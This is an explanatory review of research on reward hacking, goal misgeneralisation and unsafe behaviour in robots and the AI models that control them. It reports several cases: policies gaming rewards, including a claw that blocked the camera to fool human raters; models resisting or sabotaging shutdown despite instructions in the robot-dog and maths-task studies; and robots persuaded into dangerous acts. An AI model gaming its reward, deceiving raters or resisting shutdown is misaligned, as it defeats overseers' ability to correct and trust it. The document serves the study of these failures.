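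Leaving something out of a reward isn't always harmful. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean three rooms that matter equally to its owner. If the reward counts two of the rooms, a robot that scores higher never cleans fewer rooms than one that scores lower. But if it counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, even though the second robot is more useful to the owner.

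An obvious fix for the tidying robot is to cut the reward for hiding clutter. If that reward is 5, tidying becomes the best habit, but hiding still earns more than doing nothing, so a robot that has not yet learned to tidy may settle on hiding. At −1, the rewards rank the three habits in the same order as their value to the owner, but the robot can still mix them. If it hides the clutter on 80% of evenings, tidies on 11% and rests on the others, its average reward is 0.08, more than it would earn by doing nothing, while its average value to the owner is −0.5. Only a reward of −1.6 for hiding rules out every such mixture, because all three rewards are then exactly 0.8 times the habits' value to the owner.

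The paper's main theorem generalises this to robots that may choose their actions with any probabilities. A reward is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the designer would, or if either the reward or the designer's own scale gives every policy the same value. So no simplified reward is safe under every amount of training, unless something restricts which policies the training can reach. Such rewards do exist for a finite list of policies.

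The result concerns only what could happen, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They add that engineers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice, with some care. Their definition also counts harmless mismatches, such as a dishwashing robot that would earn no reward for solving climate change, though it could in principle do so. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard for an unhackable reward too restrictive and argues that a definition needs a threshold of true value below which a result counts as hacking.

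### A humanoid that crept, twisted and kept its feet down

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) documents several unwanted behaviours that a simulated humanoid, 1.91 metres tall and weighing 69 kilograms, learned in training. The policy controlled 11 joints in the legs and waist, while separate software moved the arms and neck. Training took about 14 hours on a laptop. The study is a preprint by a single author with no institutional affiliation, and its results come from one training run, so another run might have gone wrong in other ways. But it gives the formulas and measurements, so readers can check much of the reasoning.

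The first failure appeared when the robot was supposed to stand still. For a commanded speed of zero and an actual speed of $v$ metres per second, the reward was

$$e^{-v^2/\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = 0.5.$$

When the commanded speed is zero, the robot receives a reward of 1 for standing still. It receives 0.85 for moving at 0.2 metres per second, even though it would cover 12 metres in a minute at that speed. The policy made the robot creep forward every time the command was zero.

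This happens because the reward lost near zero speed is roughly $v^2/\sigma^2$, or $4v^2$, while any advantage of drifting, such as easier balance while stepping slightly forward, grows in proportion to $v$. Halving the speed halves the advantage but cuts the loss to a quarter, so at a low enough speed even a small advantage exceeds the loss. Suppose that drifting slowly is worth 1 point per metre per second, an invented figure. At 0.01 metres per second, the robot gains 0.01 points and loses 0.0004. Its total keeps rising with speed up to about 0.13 metres per second.

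To reduce the drift, Bora subtracted a penalty proportional to speed, $1.5\,|v|$. At 0.01 metres per second the penalty is 0.015 points, more than the 0.01 gained, and it also exceeds the gain at every lower speed. Standing still now scores best as long as drifting earns less than 1.5 points per metre per second. The measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

The waist went wrong because nothing in the reward covered it. Bora had removed the penalty on waist movement for rough ground, because it came from the settings of another robot, which turns at the hips instead. The waist then stayed twisted to its 45° limit at every step. The twisted robot still had better recorded statistics than the corrected version, with a reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%. An engineer who read only the training log would have kept the twisted robot, perhaps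 with good reason, since it fell less often. The twist counts as misbehaviour because Bora wanted a waist that could follow commands, which the reward did not cover. The final version rewards the policy for turning the waist to a commanded angle.

In the leg-lift exercise the weak point was the test that decided when the robot was ready for a harder version. The robot passed if its error, averaged over ten joints and the whole movement, stayed below 0.25 radians, or about 14°. It passed every time, while the hip that should have lifted the leg was 59° off target. A hip that misses by 59° (1.03 radians) for three tenths of the movement adds only

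$$\frac{1.03 \times 0.3}{10} \approx 0.03 \text{ radians}$$

to such an average. The robot had kept both feet on the floor. A check for falls did not help either, since a robot with both feet down is in little danger of falling. The difficulty rose seven times without a single refusal, and Bora points out that a test nobody ever fails provides no information about skill. The revised test uses the largest error of any moving joint and requires that the lifted foot carry almost no weight.

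The movement Bora had written for the robot to copy was also impossible. With the leg raised, the robot's centre of mass lay 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot that copied the movement exactly would have toppled, whatever the reward. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the amount of random variation, but none produced a one-legged stance. Leaning the supporting leg by 20° did produce one, and the raised foot stayed off the floor throughout when the motors simply played back the corrected movement.

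A push test then gave misleading results for the same, unchanged policy. In the simulator, 88% of the robots fell after a gentle sideways push of 0.5 metres per second, but only 50% fell after a push of 2 metres per second from the same side. All the robots had started walking at the same instant, so each push caught them at the same point in their stride, and the gentle push happened to come at a bad point. Testing more robots this way would only have made the wrong figure more precise. When Bora pushed each robot at a random moment, 3% of the walking robots fell at the lowest push speed and 47% at the highest. A company that relied on the first test could have concluded that its robot withstood hard pushes better than gentle ones.

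The last failure was a distribution shift, like that of the suspended H1. One policy had trained with the arms held still. When the simulated robot held an arm out sideways, the arm's weight put a steady load on a hip joint already heavily loaded by walking, and the robot fell within about two seconds, without a push or a wrong command to its legs. In later training, Bora moved the arms in many ways and gave the policy their positions and speeds. This failure may matter most to bystanders, because an ordinary request for a wave or a handshake could cause a machine that weighs as much as an adult to fall.

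### Other loopholes in robot training

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from more than 100 researchers. In one, a simulated humanoid learned to travel without using its feet. Simulators usually end a walking trial when the torso drops below a certain height, but the researchers had removed this rule to see what would happen. Their algorithm searched for as many different ways of moving as possible and sorted them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They thought the robot could not move with both feet off the ground nearly all the time. But it did so by falling over at once and sliding along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air.

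The researchers had asked for variety and the algorithm produced it, so this hardly counts as disobedience. The slide does show that even specialists can misjudge which movements a humanoid body allows, and designers cannot penalise a movement that nobody has thought of.

In the second case, people watched pairs of short video clips of a robotic claw and picked the one in which it came closer to grasping an object. A program turned their choices into the reward used to train the claw. The clips showed the scene from a single camera, and the policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to hold something it had not touched.

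Training can produce this behaviour without the policy representing a viewer. It does look like deceit, and Dharna and colleagues describe the model as deceptively shaping what the person saw. Some early clips happened to show the claw overlapping the object. Viewers preferred them, so training made the movements in those clips more likely. The team solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The tidying robot's owner would also have trouble judging depth if she rated its work from the doorway.

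*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found loopholes in rewards that other researchers use as a standard. The study compared methods in which a language model writes a reward, an algorithm trains a policy with it, and the language model revises the reward based on the result. On simulated humanoid tasks, nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural, and policies for walking and crawling flailed wildly. To check whether this was an accident of training, the researchers wrote two simple scripts, one that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock on the spot. Both earned rewards comparable to those of the trained policies, which showed that the flaw was in the reward.

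The same study included a simulated care robot whose task was to scratch a patient's itch. It did well by the benchmark's main reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. That would cause a real person severe pain. Only two people rated the videos, and both were authors, but the simulator measured the force, so that figure doesn't depend on their opinions. This is the clearest example here of a reward that encouraged dangerous behaviour, since the robot was doing roughly what the designers had scored.

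None of these cases shows how common such behaviour is. Dharna and colleagues chose their accounts because they were surprising. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that the many known flawed rewards have typically produced benign behaviour. The sliding humanoid fits that pattern better than the care robot does.

### Whether more capable learners do worse

In the tidying example, the robot that explored more possibilities did more harm. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early test of whether this happens in general. They used four simulated settings, none with a robot: road traffic, the response to an epidemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these settings, trained networks of different sizes on each reward, and scored the results by a separate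 "true" objective. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. In some settings they also varied the length of training, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations.

With five of the nine rewards, the true score dropped as the networks grew. In four of those cases, it dropped suddenly at a particular size, as the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. In the traffic setting, the true objective was a short average journey time, but the flawed reward was for a high average speed. Small networks steered a car from a slip road onto a motorway, which slowed the other drivers a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. As an invented example, suppose there are ten cars and merging slows them all to 80 kilometres an hour. If one car waits instead, the other nine drive at 100 and the average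 speed rises to 90, but the people in the waiting car never arrive.

A series of good results from smaller networks does not help robot testers predict a sudden switch. A good match between the reward and the true objective also offers little protection. In most of the settings, the two were positively correlated even for policies that exploited the difference between them. Pan and colleagues also tried several automatic detectors that compared a suspect policy with a trusted one. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, on a measure where guessing would score about 50%.

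However, four of the nine rewards caused no drop in the true score. In Riverraid, where one reward favoured surviving with as few shots as possible, larger networks flew better and also scored more points in the game, though some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start. The researchers also chose the "true" objective themselves, so the other five cases are disagreements between two scores. In the insulin example, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar by more than smaller ones did, but counted as worse because the treatment cost more, though some patients would prefer it. In the epidemic example, larger networks kept intensive-care use low but imposed restrictions early enough to be unpopular.

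### A correct reward and a wrong aim

A learned policy can go wrong even when the reward is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy learns a goal that matches the intended one only under training conditions, then competently pursues that goal when conditions change. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate this experimentally, using arcade-style games, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

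In one game, a character starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, but afterwards the researchers put it in random places. The character still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin.

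The other games produced similar results. A mouse trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. In a third game, the policy earned points only for opening chests, which each needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers later made them plentiful, the policy routinely collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worth nothing.

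Of the experiments described here, these come closest to showing a machine with a purpose of its own. The character reaches the same place in levels it has never seen, going around whatever is in the way. Nobody gave it that aim, since the reward was for reaching the coin. The aim came from an ordinary coincidence in the training levels, which made reaching the coin indistinguishable from reaching that place, and the simpler aim was easier to learn. A humanoid could acquire a comparable habit if it learned to bring tools to a worker who always stood at the same bench. If the worker moved, the robot would still carry the drill safely around every obstacle to the old bench, even though nobody was there.

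*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes policies that become incompetent in new conditions from those that competently pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a robot predicts the results of its possible movements and then picks the one it rates highest. Better predictions would make it clumsy less often, but if its ratings are wrong, they would also make it more effective at reaching the wrong result. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) requires that the system be able to do the intended task in the new conditions, so a robot that cannot find the worker at all would not meet it.

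When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the character went for it far more often. Designers can break such a coincidence once they notice it, but a factory contains many of them, and nobody can list them all in advance.

### Later evidence and the case for better learners

Most of the recent tests of how capability relates to reward hacking use language models that write code or operate software, and their results conflict. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two closely related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that the one with further reinforcement learning exploited loopholes far more often. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives the rates as 13.9% and 0.6%, but draws no general conclusion about model size from such comparisons. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that hacking appeared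 only above a certain model size in its own test environment, which resembles the sudden shifts that Pan and colleagues saw.

Other results suggest that stronger models hack less. In *SpecBench* (2026), weak and strong coding models alike passed nearly all the tests they could see, but the weaker ones did much worse on hidden tests of the same program. The gap between visible and hidden test scores, which indicates reward hacking, was therefore smaller in the stronger models, though it never reached zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less hacking among the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models and no significant trend over time. It warns that the hacking may have moved to harder tasks.

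These findings are easier to reconcile if "capability" covers two abilities. One is the ability to search for reward, which increases with more reinforcement learning and finds loopholes as well as good solutions. The other is skill at the task itself, which increases the reward a robot earns by doing the task properly. Suppose the tidying robot's designer has cut the reward for hiding clutter to 6. A clumsy robot that breaks cups might earn only 3 for tidying, so it ends up hiding things, while a more skilled one earns 8 and tidies. If the reward for hiding is still 10, greater skill doesn't help until tidying earns more than 10, and a more thorough search makes the robot more likely to discover the loophole.

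*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained models on text versions of small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety score. Training reliably raised the reward, but the safety score did not improve and sometimes fell. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* hypothesises, but did not test, that better automatic reward writing will widen the gap between a robot's score and how naturally it moves unless designers score naturalness too.

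A humanoid's lack of skill may still endanger people nearby more than any unwanted behaviour it has learned. Robots that learn better stumble less, and a robot that rarely falls is safer even if its reward is imperfect. After Bora added fast arm movements to the training, the robot's peak tilt during the quickest arm sequence dropped by more than a third, and it wandered 14 centimetres from its starting point instead of 37. Many of the defects described above also disappeared once somebody understood them, often after a small change such as an extra term in a formula or a better view for the judges.

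That record is encouraging but incomplete, because researchers can only publish the defects they have found. Someone had to notice that the waist was twisted while the statistics were improving, and that the leg had never left the floor. Dharna and colleagues advise developers to keep distrusting a new reward even after extensive testing. A defect missed in a simulator harms nobody, but a company that has sold thousands of robots with the same policy has much more to lose if it finds the defect late.

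### Why humanoids kick and punch like people

Humanoids throw kicks and punches that look human because engineers train them on recordings of humans. They can learn this alarming behaviour without exploiting a loophole.

1. A martial artist performs a kick while cameras or body sensors record the angle of every joint.
2. A program transfers the recording to the robot's joints, allowing for limbs of different lengths. The result is a list of target angles for each moment, $q_{\text{ref}}(t)$.
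3. In simulation, a policy learns to match the targets. Bora gives the usual form of the reward, which is close to 1 when the robot's own angles $q$ match the recording and falls towards 0 as they diverge:

$$e^{-\lVert q - q_{\text{ref}}(t) \rVert^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The reward compares the robot's joint angles with those in the recorded motion and includes a large penalty for falling. It has no term for an opponent, where the foot lands or whether anyone is standing there. If a kick hit someone, the impact would knock the leg off the recorded path and slightly lower the score. The policy can't learn this, because the simulation normally contains no people.

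The martial artist may well have imagined an opponent, but the recording captures only the movement, including the raised guard and the turn of the hips, and not its purpose. Spectators may still read a purpose into it.

Investigators could test for an intention to strike by running the same kick with a padded dummy in different positions. If the policy only copies a recording, the foot goes to the same place relative to the robot's body wherever the dummy stands. An aimed kick would follow the dummy, which would require a policy that receives the dummy's position and has been trained in a way that makes it steer towards it. Engineers could build such a policy for a boxing robot, and the intention to strike would then be the engineers'.

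Human recordings can also influence movements that nobody requested. In a related method, which Bora lists among the foundations of humanoid training, a second network scores how closely the robot's movement resembles a library of recordings. A robot trained this way may recover from a stumble with a human-looking lunge or leg swing. If the library contains martial arts, the recovery could look like a kick, although the movement increases the reward by keeping the robot upright.

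Copying also has limits that affect safety distances. A recorded movement is roughly possible for a humanoid because a human body has already done it, but the robot may have heavier legs or weaker ankles than the performer. If it cannot follow the recording without falling, training produces a similar movement that it can perform. This may put the feet down at different times and places. Bora's robot, for example, kept both feet on the floor. A kick can therefore reach or turn further than the recorded one, so organisers have to measure the robot's own movement to decide how far back to keep the front row.

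## Laboratory tests of robots run by general-purpose AI models

A policy that copies a recorded kick does only that, but makers want humanoids to take any request a person can put into words. This allows errors that have little to do with balance or joint angles. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) use the term misalignment for robot behaviour that violates people's values even though the user meant no harm, and they describe three forms of it.

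In reasoning misalignment, the plan itself is wrong, as when a robot works out how to switch off a building's electricity outside scheduled maintenance. In action misalignment, the robot carries out a sound plan badly, as when it plans to pick up a bag of crisps and crushes them. In reasoning-action misalignment, the movement contradicts the stated plan. In an invented example, a robot writes that a pan is too hot to hand over and then hands it over. Sinha and colleagues also include robots that do the right thing for the wrong reasons.

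All three are forms of learned misbehaviour. A mismatch between words and movement is a particular problem for investigators, because the model's written reasoning is one of the few records they can simply read. A humanoid body adds another hazard, because a robot with hands and a face can make a rude gesture or roll its eyes at its user. Sinha and colleagues class such behaviour as unsafe "content".

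Researchers have tested for such errors mainly on robot arms, mostly in simulation. Several of the studies below use LIBERO, a standard set of 40 tabletop tasks for a simulated arm. Nvidia designed GR00T, one of the tested models, for humanoids, but in these tests it controlled an arm.

### Robots that repeat the familiar task

A vision-language-action model can do well on a standard test without being given instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three models trained on LIBERO, giving them only the camera images. OpenVLA-OFT (2025) completed 69.1% of the tasks without the instruction and 97.1% with it. The figures were 51.7% and 96.9% for π0.5 (2025), and 18.5% and 94.2% for π0 (2024). In training, the scene alone had usually been enough to identify the task. In the one group of tasks where the scene stays the same and only the words vary,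 all three models completed about 10% or fewer without instructions.

The researchers then kept the scenes and changed the instructions. The new tasks were feasible but involved objects that had appeared only in the background during training, or that the models had never seen. The best of the three models, π0.5, touched the correct object in 30.8% of attempts and completed the new task in 13.2%, but completed the old task instead in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of attempts and the old one in 78.6%.

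When such a robot is asked for the cup but fetches the bowl, habit explains the result better than disobedience. In one group of tasks, the researchers removed the familiar object from the table, and the models' average success with the new instructions doubled, from 20% to 40%. Defiance would not explain why removing the object helped. The network receives the instruction, but the instruction has little influence on the robot's movements.

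The same thing happened with a physical arm. Fang and colleagues gave the model π0.5 a total of 20 demonstrations of taking the middle of three identical white cups, and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. When asked for the left cup, the arm reached the correct one in 20% of trials, and when asked for the right cup, in 30%. Picking a cup at random would have done about as well, though ten trials per instruction is a small sample.

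Their remedy is to calculate each movement twice, once from the images alone and once from the images and the instruction, and then exaggerate the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{images}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{both}} - a_{\text{images}}).$$

Suppose that, based on the images alone, a robot would move its hand 10 centimetres to the right, towards a familiar bowl, and that an instruction to take a cup on the left reduces this to 6 centimetres. The instruction has shifted the movement by 4 centimetres, and the method multiplies this shift by $\omega$. With $\omega = 1.5$, the value used for π0 and π0.5, the hand still moves 4 centimetres to the right. With $\omega = 3$, the value for OpenVLA-OFT, it moves 2 centimetres to the left, towards the cup. Larger values make the arm clumsy. The better of two versions of this method raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the correct object from 30.8% to 46.3%.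 More varied training also helped. With two demonstrations of putting a cup in a basket instead of one, success rose from two trials in ten to eight in ten.

### Instructions that make no sense

A sensible assistant would question an order to fetch something that isn't there. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight models on 1,413 simulated tasks with false premises. Some instructions contradicted themselves. Others named an object missing from the scene, described a location wrongly, or asked for something physically impossible, such as putting a cabinet inside a bowl (an invented example). For each attempt, the researchers also ran the same model on a valid version of the task from the same starting position.

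The models often carried out the original task even when the instruction no longer made sense. π0.5 did so in 77.2% of attempts, compared with a 94.5% completion rate on valid tasks. When the instruction contradicted itself, π0.5 completed the original task in 93.8% of attempts, almost the same rate as on valid tasks.

Some of these completions may be harmless or even helpful. If someone asks for the red bowl and there is only a black one, moving the black bowl may be what they wanted. But a robot that moves it without asking cannot tell whether the user misspoke or misunderstood the situation.

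OpenVLA (2024) completed 78.7% of valid tasks but only 22.5% of those with false premises. To find out whether the drop reflected caution, Hou and colleagues examined the cases in which it completed the valid version and failed the false one. In those failed attempts, the hand still moved on average 69% as far towards the original target as it had in the valid version. The start of its path was also similar, and its movements were on average only 37% smaller.

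Hou and colleagues call this pattern Failed Persistence. The robot attempts an invalid task and bungles it, so a test that recorded only the outcome could count its failure as a refusal. The difference matters to anyone standing next to the arm, because a robot that has refused stays still instead of attempting the task. The pattern appeared in all eight models, although the failures varied widely and many did not fit it.

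Telling the models to check the premises first, and to hold back if they found a conflict, did not reliably help, and none of the eight improved on all four measures of movement. The completion rate of π0-FAST (2025) fell by 20.8 percentage points on tasks with false premises, but also by 38.8 points on valid ones, which suggests that the extra text mostly disrupted it. This fits the finding that words have little influence on such models. They are also trained on demonstrations of people doing tasks, which include few examples of declining one. However, models can be trained to refuse. Hou and colleagues cite a 2025 project whose model learned to detect false premises and correct the user before acting.

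### Tasks completed unsafely

A robot can follow a sensible instruction and still cause damage. Standard tests record whether it completes the task, such as putting a bottle on a shelf, but not whether its arm knocks a salt shaker off the counter in the process. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds eight kinds of safety rule to existing simulated tasks without changing the tasks. An attempt counts as unsafe if, for example, a contact exceeds 200 newtons (about the weight of 20 kilograms), an object unrelated to the task moves more than 5 millimetres, or a held object tilts more than 15° while being carried. Each rule applies only to tasks where it makes sense, so the tilt rule doesn't apply to putting a bottle in a wine rack, which requires tilting it.

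Of the 24 models in the study, 15 had success rates above 90% on the LIBERO tabletop tasks, but they broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of their attempts. In a set of kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of each model's successful attempts were unsafe.

These figures depend on where the researchers drew the lines. A contact of 201 newtons breaks the same rule as one of 500. Fan and colleagues therefore also score the severity of each violation:

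$$d = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{measured value} - \text{limit}}{\text{severe value} - \text{limit}}\right).$$

The limit for contact force is 200 newtons and the severe value is 400, so a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, one of 300 scores 0.5, and one of 400 or more scores 1. Models can rank differently on the number of unsafe successes and on average severity. In the kitchen, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes of nine models, but its violations were the most severe on average.

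Some tasks may be impossible to do without breaking a rule. Every successful attempt to move an object from a drawer to the counter broke at least one rule, whichever model was used. The robot arm may be unable to empty the drawer without bumping something, or the rule may be too strict. Fan and colleagues leave the question open.

The simulated scenes contained no people, so the results measure careless handling of objects, not how often people would be injured. The simulator also calculates brief impacts imperfectly, but 4 of 26 successful attempts in a small trial with a physical arm were unsafe too, which suggests that the simulator is not the only cause. Excessive force typically lasted a fifth of a second or less and gave little advance warning, which would be worrying if the same happened with robots among people. A tilted cup usually stayed tilted for dozens of control steps.

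Fan and colleagues point out that neither the training nor the usual tests penalise an unsafe route to the goal. They tried to correct this in π0.5 by assembling 607 pairs of attempts from 1,600 it had made at one group of tasks. Both attempts in a pair started from the same position and succeeded, but only one was safe, and they trained the model to prefer the safe one. The share of safe attempts rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%, while the success rate fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%.

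### Recognising danger

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tests whether a model that might plan a robot's actions can recognise a physical risk. The 2025 version of its benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, has three parts. In the first, the model judges the risk and severity of injuries in situations described in words or shown in pictures. In the second, it receives the limits of a particular robot body, such as its maximum force or reach, and its answers must stay within them. The third uses videos in which a danger develops. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), this version covers rare injuries better than the previous one, and the laboratory generated the videos with its own AI.

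Models did poorly when they had to consider several things at once, such as which objects in a photograph a particular arm could lift without exceeding its limit. *ARC* (2026), a paper that proposes a scheme for governing robots, reports that no leading model kept its rate of violations below 30% when it had to combine the robot's limits, physics and images. The models it names, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all date from 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), the benchmark's own paper, found that performance also depended on whether the model received text or another kind of input. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning produced the best results on the safety limits.

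The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Google's Gemini Robotics 2 models on 30 July 2026. *ARC* argues that even a good result would show only how a model behaves under test conditions, and would not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. *ARC* promotes its own scheme, but the objection is sound, because a model can correctly identify boiling water as a burn hazard and still control an arm that spills it.

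A model can also misjudge when to act. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that this 2026 model can identify key moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If the coffee flows at 50 millilitres a second, stopping that late adds nearly 50 millilitres to a full cup.

### Whether stronger models are safer

Stronger models are safer in some respects. The table combines results from Hou and colleagues with the tabletop results from Fan and colleagues. The last column includes both failed and successful attempts.

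| Model | Year | Valid tasks completed | Original task completed despite a false premise | Attempts that broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 2024 | 78.7% | 22.5% | 22.6% |
| π0-FAST | 2025 | 83.4% | 44.8% | 28.2% |
| UniVLA | 2025 | 84.1% | 59.5% | 20.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Series began in 2025 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 28.0% |
| π0 | 2024 | 93.1% | 57.6% | 22.5% |
| π0.5 | 2025 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 22.4% |
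| OpenVLA-OFT | 2025 | 98.3% | 71.1% | 19.9% |
| VLA-JEPA | 2026 | 99.0% | 69.1% | Not tested |

The three models that completed the most valid tasks also completed the most tasks with false premises. Their skill made them better at doing the wrong thing, as with the game character that dodged every obstacle but ran past the coin. The last column has no such clear order. Fan and colleagues compared the models, leaving out five of the kitchen models, and found that the more successful ones tended to be somewhat safer within the same group of tasks. The rank correlation was 0.34, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

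How two kitchen models from 2026 compare on safety depends on whether failed attempts are counted. In 100 attempts, GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 would complete about 43 tasks, 20 of them unsafely, leaving 23 safe completions. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 would complete about 82, 38 of them unsafely, leaving 44. But when failed attempts are included, both models broke a safety rule in about half of all attempts.

Less capable models are not safer. Fan and colleagues found violations in 58% of failed attempts and 22% of successful ones. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), which tested models in 66 basic scenarios, likewise reports that weaker models fail more dangerously. It also found that changes to the scene or the camera image reduced safety far more than ordinary changes in wording.

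*Inspect Robots* (October 2026) tested six 2026 models by giving them control of robots and four unsafe instructions, including one to mutilate a human-shaped doll. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused that instruction in most trials but went ahead in others. The paper does not list the other two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, among those that mostly refused. Capability alone doesn't explain the difference, because Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's lighter, cheaper line. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) reports that users can talk AI-controlled robots into dangerous acts even when the robots reject openly malicious commands.

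### A robot dog and its shutdown button

The failures with robot arms look like habit, clumsiness or poor judgement. On 12 February 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies whether people can keep control of AI, published a test that comes much closer to disobedience. A language model had the task of patrolling a room with a four-legged robot dog, which it steered by issuing movement commands based on images from the dog's camera. Pressing a big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action.

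*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that after seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made the resistance less frequent but did not eliminate it in the simulated trials.

The physical robot's result of 3 in 10 is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so it may have resisted as often as the simulated one, or much less often. The simulated trials with the explicit instruction are the best evidence of disobedience, because the model had been told to allow the shutdown and sometimes resisted it. In the other trials, the model had a task to finish and saw someone press a button, but had no instruction about which should take priority.

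The robot was not a humanoid, and Palisade designed the scenario so that a shutdown would interrupt the task and the model could interfere with the shutdown mechanism. The model could not have interfered with a switch that cut the battery's circuit. The test shows that a language model controlling a robot can resist shutdown when the conditions allow it, but not how often robots in homes or factories would. A humanoid body would probably make little difference to how often a model resists, since the same model could run either machine. It might make more difference to what the robot could do next, because a humanoid has hands.

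### Ambiguous instructions or self-preservation

Palisade had found similar behaviour in 2025 in language models that were not controlling a robot. Each model worked through a series of maths problems and partway through received a warning that requesting the next problem would shut it down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown and carried on.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside AI models, replied that year with *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The team argued that the models had received two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, with no clear ranking. It rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) 1,000 times under each set of instructions. With no advance instruction about shutdowns, the model complied at once in 7% of runs. When told that a shutdown might come and that it should comply, it did so in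 84%. When also told that the shutdown took priority over everything else, and how to comply, it did so in 100%.

The low figure of 7% overstates the resistance, because the team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even looking around the computer before complying. In some runs the model just stopped, apparently treating that as the way to accept a shutdown.

Two further experiments tested for a survival drive. The team told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and it still complied every time. They also delayed the shutdown until after the maths problems were finished, without the clarified instructions, and Gemini again complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini (both 2025) also complied in all 500 runs each. Zero failures in those 1,000 runs rules out a true failure rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, at least for that wording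 and task. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small independent check on o4-mini. It resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's.

In 89% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game may think the warning is part of the puzzle. The robot dog's big red button could also have seemed like part of the challenge.

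Palisade's fuller account, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), appeared in a journal and reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. The researchers agree that the strength and clarity of the instruction matter, but argue that a lack of clarity does not fully explain the resistance, because some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told not to. Models also obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes, than when it was in the user's message. This surprised the researchers, and it should concern robot makers, who would naturally put a safety rule in the system prompt.

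*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all from 2025, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow it. Adding that instruction to the user's message cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was told that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% only when it was told that shutdown had priority over any other instruction.

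Ambiguity explains the results for Gemini, o3 and GPT-5 well, but it explains Grok 4's 67% less well, since a person would hardly find that instruction unclear. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified wording in its own version of the test and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's own wording. This supports the claim that models are very sensitive to wording, which is a problem for someone who has to shout an instruction at a robot and can't test the wording first.

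Thorstad gives four reasons for caution about drawing larger conclusions. The task involved no serious harm, the evidence came from one study of one task, the problem occurred mainly in one model once the instructions were clear, and even clearer instructions removed it. The robot dog test slightly weakens the second reason because it used a different task in a physical setting, but the same organisation designed both tests.

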